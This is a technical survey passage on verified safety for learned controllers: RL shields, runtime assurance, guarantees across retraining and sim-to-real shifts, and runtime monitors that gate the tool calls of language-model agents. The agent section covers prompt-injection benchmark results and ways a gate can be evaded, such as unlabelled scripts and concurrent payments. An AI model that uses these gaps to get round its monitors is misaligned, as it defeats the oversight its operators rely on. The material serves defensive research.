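In the model, a level above 99 litres counts as an overflow. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, any level above 97 is too high, because 2 litres may flow in and none out. With two more seconds, the limit is 95, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because 3 litres could flow out before the valve may open again. The model has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

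The safety proof is a short induction. The run starts in the safe region, every state there has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another state in the region. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses. The starting condition is necessary because no shield can guarantee safety from states outside the region, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks no more than it has to, because for every action it blocks, some environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation.

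### A driving monitor

Sometimes a formula can describe the safe region, and then nobody has to list its states. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car at position x that must not pass a stop sign at position m. Its speed is v, it can brake at b or accelerate at A, and it makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. The safe region is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that the car can still stop in time. The monitor always allows braking, but it allows acceleration only if:

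2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

The condition comes from the worst case, in which the car accelerates until its next choice and then brakes. While accelerating, it travels vε + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. It then needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Requiring the two distances to sum to at most m − x, and multiplying by 2b, gives the condition above.

With b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s², ε = 0.1 seconds and v = 20 m/s, the right-hand side is 400 + 8 × 4.02 = 432.16, so the gap must be at least 432.16/12, or about 36.0 metres. The car travels about 2 metres while accelerating and 34 metres while braking. The controller in the earlier example, which braked only when the gap was under 10 metres, could not have crashed with this monitor in place.

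The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that combine control decisions with continuous motion. Leaving out the conditions on the signs of v, A and b, the claim is:

v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [(brake, or accelerate if allowed; move for up to ε seconds)*] x ≤ m

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that x ≤ m holds in every state the program can reach. Engineers can prove this in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and one proof covers all speeds, distances and braking strengths.

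Full braking acts as a backup controller here. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, in which an unverified controller normally runs the system and a verified one takes over when necessary. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces shielding back to the simplex architecture, an early form of runtime assurance. The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. A simple backup is easier to verify, but it makes the safe region smaller. For example, if the backup can only brake, the safe region excludes states where only steering would avoid an obstacle.

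### Shields during training and in operation

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions, so the training itself can cause accidents. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated aircraft to avoid an intruder. Without a shield, it crashed about 987 times in 400,000 training steps and 25 times in 10,000 testing steps. With a shield, it never crashed in either phase.

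A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions before each choice or correct a forbidden choice afterwards. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both versions from the same set of allowed actions. Correcting afterwards also works for a policy trained without a shield.

If a shield corrects actions during training, the designer has to decide what reward the policy gets for the action it originally chose. This can be a penalty or the reward earned by the shield's replacement action. In either case, the trained policy may still choose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on after deployment.

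The evidence on penalties is mixed. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' two grid worlds, only a version without penalties found the best route, while in the other a shielded learner with penalties reached the maximum reward. Fulton and colleagues found that penalties lowered performance and didn't steer the policy away from unsafe states.

Shields can also speed up learning. In an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car with a shield learned more quickly to drive around a block and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

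### Allowing a small risk

The shields described so far block every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. This may rule out almost every action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) report in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in a slippery corridor next to a pit, such a shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent that optimized only for reward.

A common alternative, the δ-shield, blocks only actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. But it doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks add up over a run.

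Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can both keep the total risk below a given limit and leave every safe policy alone. In their counterexample, a robot comes to one of two rotten bridges, each with probability one half, and the limit on accidents is 50%. It can walk around the bridge safely, or cross it and certainly fall. A policy that crosses only one of the two bridges falls half the time, which meets the limit, but a policy that crosses whichever bridge it reaches always falls. In any one run, the shield can check the policy's choice at only one bridge, so it can't tell these policies apart when the robot tries to cross. Blocking the crossing may interfere with a safe policy, while allowing it may let through the one that always falls.

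One solution is to settle in advance which bridge the robot may cross. Heck and colleagues' online shield does this gradually. It first allows only the safest actions and records the actions the agent would have chosen. After each run it allows those actions too, as long as the worst policy then permitted still meets the limit. It must not update during a run, because it could then allow the crossing at whichever bridge the robot had reached.

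The table gives results for agents that ignored safety. Each cell shows the probability of an accident and, for the shields, the share of the agent's choices they allowed.

| Task and risk limit | No shield | Classical shield | δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, allowed 2% | 0%, allowed 2% | 10.0%, allowed 20% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, allowed 21% | 24.0%, allowed 100% | 16.0%, allowed 54% |
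| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, allowed 77% | 47.9%, allowed 100% | 1.0%, allowed 79% |

In these cases the δ-shield either allowed everything or behaved like the classical shield. The online shield met every limit, though in the power task it allowed barely more than the classical shield.

Another solution is to have the policy declare how it will divide up its risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that gives each run a risk budget. With every action, the policy must assign a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets can't exceed the current budget. The robot could assign 100% to the left bridge and 0% to the right one, which averages 50%. This shield admits every safe policy, and it doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the declared budgets cover the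 branch that the shield can't check.

### Switching the shield on only where needed

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) examines the best five of more than 250 policies trained to steer an agent around obstacles. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs on which it would act unsafely. A shield prevented all collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions but had to check every one, so running the policy took 31 to 40 times as long.

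They therefore combined shielding with verification, in five steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into regions, and use sampling to estimate where the policy always acts safely.
2. Verify each region that seems safe. If the verifier finds a counterexample, count the region as unsafe.
3. Merge the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones, so that checking whether an input lies in one is fast.
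4. If it helps, compress the list of unsafe regions into a logical formula.
5. In operation, run the shield only when the input lies in an unsafe region.

The shield was then active in 29% to 45% of steps, and running the policy took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. Corsi and colleagues left out step 4 in these tests because it made the check slightly slower.

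On a second task, robot navigation without a map, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. But the researchers skipped step 2 on this task to save time, so that result relies on sampling and isn't a proof. Unlike an ordinary shield, the combined method does not keep its guarantee when engineers retrain the policy.

### When the environment model is wrong

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 6. If it starts to brake 36 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, it hits the obstacle at more than 10 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed. This limit is explicit in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, where a run counts as a success once the environment does something the model rules out, so the guarantee no longer covers it.

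Engineers can assume the worst case from the start, so that with b = 4 the monitor requires a gap of 53 metres. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields start from such cautious bounds and tighten them as measurements come in. Each update uses part of a fixed budget for statistical error, and the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus that budget. The policy can choose which measurements to combine, but the choice can't depend on their values, because the policy could then select the most favourable ones. The proof still assumes the designer has correctly described the noise and the range of possible environments.

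Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to estimate a set of possible values for each unknown probability, then build the shield for the worst values in these sets. More samples shrink the sets and make the shield less restrictive. Collecting data during operation is harder because the agent also has to explore beyond the actions the shield allows. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off between safety and exploration.

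Sometimes the model's logic is wrong, not just its numbers. Georgescu and colleagues tested a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which the pump could ignite. The original model assumed high water and methane never occur together. When they did, no action satisfied both rules, and a fixed shield that had always succeeded in training failed in every test. An adaptive shield detected the false assumption, changed the first rule to "run when the water is high, unless there is methane", and succeeded every time.

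However, that success is measured against the changed rule. The method can meet its guarantees partly because it is allowed to weaken them. An engineer may prefer to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

### Large state spaces

The amount of computation needed to find a safe region is proportional to the number of states, according to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). Even a system with ten variables, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ states.

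The usual reply is that the shield's model needs only the variables that matter for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues put a shield around a policy that plays the submarine game Seaquest using images of the screen. The shield used only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board, which they read from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure these values, and if a network estimated them from images, the proof would not cover its errors. Fulton and colleagues detect objects by comparing parts of the picture with stored templates, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the matching is robust.

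Formulas such as the driving monitor avoid listing states but require human work. Of the 32 proofs in Feng and colleagues' case studies, 27 were automatic or needed only trivial guidance, and an experienced user can do each of the other five in under an hour. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields partly to the effort of building models, and offers ready-made ones for small grid worlds.

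### Lost performance and unfinished tasks

A shield guarantees that an action is safe, but not that it is the best safe action. Feng and colleagues' experiments show that shielding can therefore reduce reward. The table gives the average reward in testing and the crashes in training without a shield; the shielded policies never crashed.

| Task | Crashes, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
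|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Most of the lost reward came from using a fixed, cautious model. The river example shows this best, because the robot has to use its lamp to find a bridge, and a shield that can't incorporate the bridge's position never lets the robot cross. The adaptive shields slowed training by at most 15%.

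Penalties for unsafe behaviour can lower a policy's score more than a shield does. In Georgescu and colleagues' version of Seaquest, oxygen ran out faster in testing than in training. Two methods that trained with safety constraints always obeyed the oxygen rule but scored only 20 and 22 points. A policy with an adaptive shield also obeyed it and scored 59.

A car that stops far from the sign and never moves again satisfies the driving monitor. Georgescu and colleagues' shields partly address this problem by blocking actions that would make the goal unachievable. In the mine, one goal is to eventually clear high water. This is possible only if the methane keeps going away for long enough to pump, so the model has to include that assumption. But the shield only keeps the goal achievable, and a policy can still put off pumping forever.

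Setting a deadline solves this because it turns the goal into a safety property. The shield can then let the policy wait until the last moment at which pumping would still clear the water in time, and turn the pump on then if the policy hasn't. This requires the model to include a minimum rate at which the pump lowers the water and a maximum time that the methane can stay. If the deadline is too tight for the worst case, the safe region is empty and no shield exists.

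## Does a guarantee survive a change of model, simulator or environment?

Engineers often deploy a system that differs from the one they verified. They may verify a small copy of a policy because the original is too big, compress a network after verifying it, or check a robot in a simulator and then use it in a warehouse. The guarantee carries over if they can bound the effect of the change and the property originally held by a margin larger than that bound; otherwise they need a new proof.

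### From a simplified copy to the original network

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained teams of simulated drones to capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid while exchanging short coded messages. The networks controlling the drones were too complex for a model checker, so Farooq and Iqbal trained a decision tree to imitate each one (distillation). A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance, whose answers determine the action. In teams of five, each tree had about 1,800 questions and matched its network's action in 97.9% of test cases.

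The model checker found that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks to see whether the results carried over:

| Event in a run of up to 200 steps | Trees, model checker | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| All drones keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

So the carry-over is measured and not proved. Farooq and Iqbal do give a bound. A tree and its network produce the same run until they first disagree, so if they disagree on a share ε of choices and a run has H steps:

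P(violation by the network) ≤ P(violation by the tree) + H·ε

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the collision risk below the 1% limit, the tree and the network could disagree on at most 0.0035% of choices.

The results for the trees aren't strict proofs either. The model checker analysed two drones at a time and replaced the others with behaviour estimated from 1,000 runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points. This is already above the 1% limit, so they are wrong to conclude that the total stays below it.

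The simulations may be the better evidence about the networks. If 20 of 10,000 independent runs end in a collision, we can be 99% confident that the true collision rate is below 0.4%, without using the trees.

To prove that a property carries over, engineers need a limit on the difference for all inputs. Two networks f and g are ε-equivalent on a set X if:

for every x in X: |f(x) − g(x)| < ε

Suppose the copy g never predicts more than 90 hours for a heavily vibrating bearing, and its predictions always stay within ε = 5 hours of the original f's. Then f never predicts more than 95 hours for such a bearing. If the outputs are scores for different actions, the two networks are certain to rank the same action highest only where the best score exceeds the next best by at least 2ε.

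As with monotonicity, bounding each network separately gives loose bounds on their difference. If f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 2.01x for x between 0 and 1, the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 2.01, but the true difference is at most 0.01. *ReluDiff* (2020) therefore tracks the difference between matching neurons, layer by layer. Teuber, Kern and colleagues improved this approach in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) with a tool called VeryDiff. When they compared handwritten-digit networks with versions that had some weights removed, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases and α,β-CROWN in 175. VeryDiff needs two networks with the same number of layers, so it can't compare a network with a decision tree.

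A pruned classifier usually doesn't choose the same class as the original network everywhere in a large input region, because removing weights changes some answers. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network's confidence is above a threshold. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18.

### From one version of a network to the next

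A retrained network needs its own proof, but the verifier can reuse some of the earlier work.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built IVAN, a tool that starts from the final cases of the old network's branch-and-bound proof. It drops splits that helped little and prioritizes those that helped most. IVAN recomputes the bounds for every case with the new weights, so it produces a complete proof about the new network.

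Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. For image classifiers, it was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying the rounded network from scratch, and for aircraft collision avoidance it was 3.8 times as fast. In the best case, the time fell from 76 seconds to 1.7. IVAN helps less when the new network differs more from the original. When the researchers changed every weight at random by 2%, it was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but with changes of 10% it was slower than starting from scratch on four of five networks.

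*MUC-G4* (2025) found that old proofs are more reusable after rounding than after removing weights, though the method's overall running time was sometimes unsatisfactory. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses work across different questions about the same network. It records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can't occur, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

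In one situation, Ugare and colleagues proved that the property itself carries over, with no new run of the verifier. Suppose that training changes only the weights of the last layer. Let m be the margin by which the old proof established the property, R the largest possible size of the last layer's input, and c the size of the coefficients that the property applies to the outputs. The property survives if:

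size of the weight change ≤ m/(c·R)

With m = 0.5, c = 1 and R = 10, the weights can change by up to 0.05. A change of that size moves the checked quantity by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is the margin. The theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers.

Someone who buys a fine-tuned model may not be able to see its weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a supplier can prove that an update stays within an agreed limit without revealing the weights. The limit can be on the update's size, its sparsity (how few weights it changes) or its rank, which measures how complex the pattern of changes is. Such a proof doesn't show that a property survives the update, and a low-rank update can still be very large. But if the update changes only the last layer, a size limit below m/(c·R) would be enough to show that the property survives.

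### From a simulator to reality

Suppose a simulated robot always stays at least 0.5 metres further from a wall than it has to. If the real robot is never more than 0.3 metres from its simulated position, it has at least 0.2 metres to spare. In general:

simulated margin > η and |real position − simulated position| ≤ η at all times → the property holds in reality

If the gap η is 0.6 metres, the real robot may still be safe, but the simulation doesn't prove it. The argument also works for temporal-logic formulas made from such distances. Their margins are minimums and maximums of the individual margins, so if each individual margin changes by at most η, the margin of the whole formula does too.

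Engineers have to estimate η from measurements. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) does this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, using a model that can only drive forward and turn. Each trial starts the robot in a random state, gives it a random command, and compares its position after one time step with the model's prediction. The largest difference in N trials is the estimate of η. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the difference in a new random trial will be no larger than this estimate with probability at least 1 − ε. For 99% confidence and a probability of at least 99%, N must be at least 459.

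Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances of up to this size to the simulator and verified the controller there. The real robots reached their goals and avoided obstacles without further tuning.

The measured gap covers only one step, though, and gaps can build up. If a deviation can grow by a factor L per step and each step adds up to η₁, the gap after T steps can reach:

η₁ · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

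With η₁ = 1 centimetre and 100 steps, this is about 5 centimetres for L = 0.8, 1 metre for L = 1, and more than a kilometre for L = 1.1. The chances of failure also add up, so a 1% chance per step guarantees nothing over 100 steps. Getting the total down to 1% takes about 46,000 trials, and the trials have to resemble the situations the controller will meet. Random disturbances tend to cancel out, but a worn wheel pulls the robot to the same side at every step.

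Engineers can avoid the build-up by comparing whole runs and recording the largest gap in each. That estimate covers the entire run, but only for the controller they tested.

Using one value of η for every situation can be too cautious, because a model may be accurate at low speed and poor in fast turns. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) let the gap depend on the state and the command, and treat it as a disturbance when they design the controller. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a network to estimate the gap and give a guarantee that also covers states without data. Such a guarantee needs a limit on how fast the gap can change between measured states. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant as this limit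 and gives a bound that holds with a stated probability.

In both studies by Sangeerth and colleagues, the "real" system was a detailed simulator. Their guarantees link a simple model to that simulator, and the gap between the simulator and a physical robot still has to be measured.

Other results assume that the real environment belongs to a known family of simulated ones. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) uses this assumption to study how much performance a policy loses in reality, which is not a safety property. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) bounds a safety cost. The expected cost in reality exceeds the limit used in training by at most a constant times the error in estimating which environment the policy is in. To meet a given limit in reality, a designer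 therefore has to train the policy to a stricter one.

### Learned world models

A world model is a simulator that an agent learns from its own experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for world models that a model checker can analyse while the agent is still learning.

A proof about a world model applies to the real environment only if the model's error is bounded. Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε. Its estimate of the risk over T steps is then off by at most T·ε, because each step adds at most ε to the error. If the model gives a risk of 1% over 100 steps and ε is 0.0001, the true risk is at most 2%.

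Delgrange writes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the agent's data keep coming from the same distribution, or that the agent has already explored everywhere. For example, a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor might discover a shortcut, and its world model might predict that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates during operation, so that the verifier can treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data.

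### Shifts of limited size

Engineers may also want to know how often a policy will fail in new environments after training it in N randomly chosen ones. The failure rate in training is too optimistic, because the policy has adapted to those environments. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Lindemann and colleagues compare with conformal prediction, correct for this. They apply to a policy drawn at random from a distribution Q that training produces. Let P be a distribution chosen before training. A standard version says that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments:

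true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q away from P. With N = 1,000, KL = 5 and δ = 0.01, the correction is about 8.3 percentage points, so if the failure rate in training is 2%, the upper bound for new environments is 10.3%.

The bound on the failure rate holds if the new environments come from the same distribution as the old ones. If they don't, the failure rate can exceed the bound by at most s, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For example, if s is 3 percentage points, a bound of 10.3% rises to 13.3%.

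The same allowance works for conformal prediction. To get 95% coverage after a shift of up to 3%, engineers can choose a radius with 98% coverage on the old distribution. If the shift could be 5% or more, this method gives no finite radius. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies such corrections to temporal-logic rules for systems designed in simulators, and allows other measures of the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends this to rules about space and time.

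The 2023 method assumes engineers already know a limit on the shift, which simulated data alone can't provide. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small amount of deployment data to estimate how the distribution has changed, then weights the old cases accordingly. If children make up 10% of the pedestrians in the old data but 30% on the new street, each child's error counts three times as much. The weights correct for a change in the mix of pedestrians, but not for any change in how children behave on the new street.

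### From one component to the whole system

Suppose an aircraft's controller keeps it on the taxiway as long as the position estimates are within 1 metre of the truth. A proof that the estimates are always within 0.8 metres completes the argument, but a proof for 1.2 metres doesn't. This is assume-guarantee reasoning. For two components M₁ and M₂, an assumption A and a property P, the rule is:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

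Finding a suitable assumption A is difficult. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the weakest one, which allows every sequence of estimates that keeps the system safe. Its example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

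M₁ consists of the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion, and M₂ consists of the camera and the network. The algorithm analyses only M₁:

1. Allow the network to give any estimate at any time, and mark every state of M₁ that breaks a safety rule.
2. Work backwards, marking each state from which M₁ could reach a marked state before the network's next estimate.
3. Forbid the estimates that lead to a marked state. If the available information can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one, treat it as unsafe.

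With three ranges for the distance and three for the heading, M₁ has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges for the distance, M₁ has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301. Computing it takes 82 seconds.

The network's estimate doesn't always have to be right. When the aircraft is far to one side of the line and pointing well away from the line's direction, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because they all make the controller turn the same way. Păsăreanu and colleagues use such conditions as requirements for testing the network.

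TaxiNet was not proved to meet the assumption. A proof would require a model of the camera and everything it might see. Instead, a monitor checks TaxiNet's estimates during operation and stops the system if they violate the assumption. With the monitor, the system is safe in the paper's model, but the monitor may stop it often. In calculations based on 11,108 pictures, the probability of a stop approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

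The algorithm doesn't use the network to compute the assumption, so the assumption stays valid when engineers retrain or replace the network. They only have to check the new network against the assumption or keep the monitor running. If they change the controller or the aircraft, they have to compute a new assumption. In the aircraft model, each command has exactly one result, so a gust of wind or a slippery taxiway could invalidate the guarantee.

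### Which guarantees survive

The table compares the main types of guarantee. "Retraining" includes any other change to the weights.

| Guarantee | After retraining | After a change of environment |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit built into the model | still holds | still holds |
| Property proved for all inputs, such as monotonicity | needs a new proof, unless the margin covers the change | still holds |
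| Local robustness around test data | needs a new proof, unless the margin covers the change | still true, but new inputs may lie outside the checked regions |
| Conformal region or estimated failure rate | needs new data | needs new data or an allowance for a limited shift |
| Proof about a policy and its environment | needs a new proof, unless the margin covers the change | holds if the environment model includes the change or the margin covers it |
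| Shield that can override every action | still holds | holds if the environment model includes the change |

The first two types of guarantee still hold when the environment changes because they concern only the model's inputs and outputs. For the same reason, they aren't enough to show that a whole run is safe.

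## What can be guaranteed about agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools. The model writes a structured request, such as "pay $250 for invoice 7", a program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. An engineer can't prove much about the model itself, because it is too large for the verifiers described earlier and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the harmful texts.

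Tool calls are much easier to describe, because each has a name and a list of arguments. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its calls. Researchers therefore state properties of the trace of calls and assume that the model might request anything. The method resembles shielding, but a rule about the order of calls usually needs no model of the environment, because the trace shows whether the agent has followed the rule.

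### From a sentence to a verdict

Take the rule "no payment before approval". In temporal logic it becomes:

always (pay → earlier approve)

Here "earlier approve" is true if an approval appears at some previous step. A program can turn this formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one call at a time. Three states are enough:

| Current state | Next call is "approve" | Next call is "pay" | Any other call |
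|---|---|---|---|
| No approval yet | Approved | Violated | No approval yet |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Every run starts in the first state. The trace "look up invoice, approve, pay" ends in "approved", so it satisfies the rule. The trace "look up invoice, pay, approve" reaches "violated" at its second call, and the later approval can't undo that. A gate prevents violations by running the automaton on each call before it takes effect and blocking any call that would lead to "violated".

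The formula also settles something the sentence left open, because one approval now permits every later payment. If each invoice needs its own approval, the rule is:

for every invoice i: always (pay(i) → earlier approve(i))

There may be any number of invoices, so the monitor has to keep a separate copy of the automaton for each one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic with such variables, which can also express time limits, such as requiring consent within the last 24 hours. The new formula still lets the agent pay the same invoice twice on one approval, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

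Xiao and colleagues' system handles rules about the future differently. If a rule says that a receipt must eventually follow every payment, the system keeps checking for the receipt after a payment and reports a failure if the session ends without one. By then there is no call left to block. This fits Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties.

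### What the proof covers

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives four conditions under which a gate keeps an agent's completed actions within a safety rule:

1. Every action with an effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles actions one at a time and checks each against the true record of completed actions.
3. The gate rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. If the gate rejects an action or fails to reach a verdict, the action doesn't happen.

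The proof is a short induction, like the one for a shield. An empty record satisfies the rule, and the gate allows an action only if the record will still satisfy the rule afterward. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds if the owner retrains or replaces the model.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent may spend at most 1,000 dollars and requests two payments of 600 dollars at the same time. If the gate checks both requests against a record that shows no spending, it allows both, and the agent spends 1,200 dollars.

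The conditions also depend on labels. Someone has to write the code that decides which calls count as "pay" and which events count as "approve". Ferrando notes that a model's claim that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. If the agent runs a script that makes an unapproved payment and the recorder logs only "run script", the recorded trace satisfies the rule even though the agent broke it. The theorem therefore guarantees that no recorded trace breaks the rule. This guarantee extends to the agent's actual actions only if the system records every action and labels it correctly.

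Kekatos and colleagues tested how well existing records support monitoring. They applied five rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its task. In runs with the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so every payment looks unapproved, and checking for earlier approval adds nothing to a list of risky actions. The monitoring software did not cause the problem, since three independent monitoring tools flagged exactly the same 347 of 483 attacks on a second benchmark.

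### Rules checked during a run

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. This rule asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. Only some of these responses can support a guarantee, because if the model reconsiders, the outcome depends on the model again.

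AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions in its developers' tests. With AgentSpec's rules, a simulated household robot completed none of the dangerous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. Without them, it completed as many as 79% in one category, breaking and dropping things. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so these results don't show how well the rules would work against a hazard that nobody had listed.

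VIGIL, described by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, checks rules that follow a particular object through a run. It is meant for "skills", packages of instructions and tools that companies supply for agents, whose documentation states in ordinary language how an agent may use them. In one recorded run, an agent estimated how a car's camera was moving and used the estimate to pick out moving objects in a video. The specification required this:

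always (use(x) and x needs validation → earlier validate(x))

An agent validated its final output but never its motion estimate, although every call looked normal by itself. VIGIL turns the agent's trace and the rule it broke into a logical formula. An SMT solver then finds that the two are inconsistent and identifies the call responsible.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver decides each formula exactly, so the errors presumably arise earlier, when VIGIL turns raw calls into events and documentation into rules. Li and colleagues confirmed violations in 34 of 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks.

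### Generating only compliant calls

A gate that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, makes the model replace forbidden calls and controls how it writes the replacements. With open models, it discards the forbidden call and has the model continue from where the call began. With commercial models, whose word probabilities are not fully available, it has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with a small open model, the first method used up to 40% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and up to 54% fewer output tokens.

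Agent-C's rules can also refer to data held by the tools. Before the agent opens an order, for example, it must have looked up the customer successfully, and the order must belong to that customer. For each proposed call, a solver answers this question:

is there any way to continue the trace after this call so that every rule holds at the end?

Agent-C allows a call if its solver finds that the agent could still satisfy the rules afterwards. Under the rule "close every file you open", for example, an agent may open a file because it could still close it later. The solver doesn't predict whether it will, so Kamath and colleagues' theorem covers only runs that Agent-C has approved as complete. If the model tries to stop with a file still open, the run ends in an error state, which the theorem doesn't cover.

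Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table covers only the ordinary tasks. "Safe and completed" is the share of tasks that the agent finished correctly without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Compliant, no guardrail | Compliant, Agent-C | Safe and completed, no guardrail | Safe and completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
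| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
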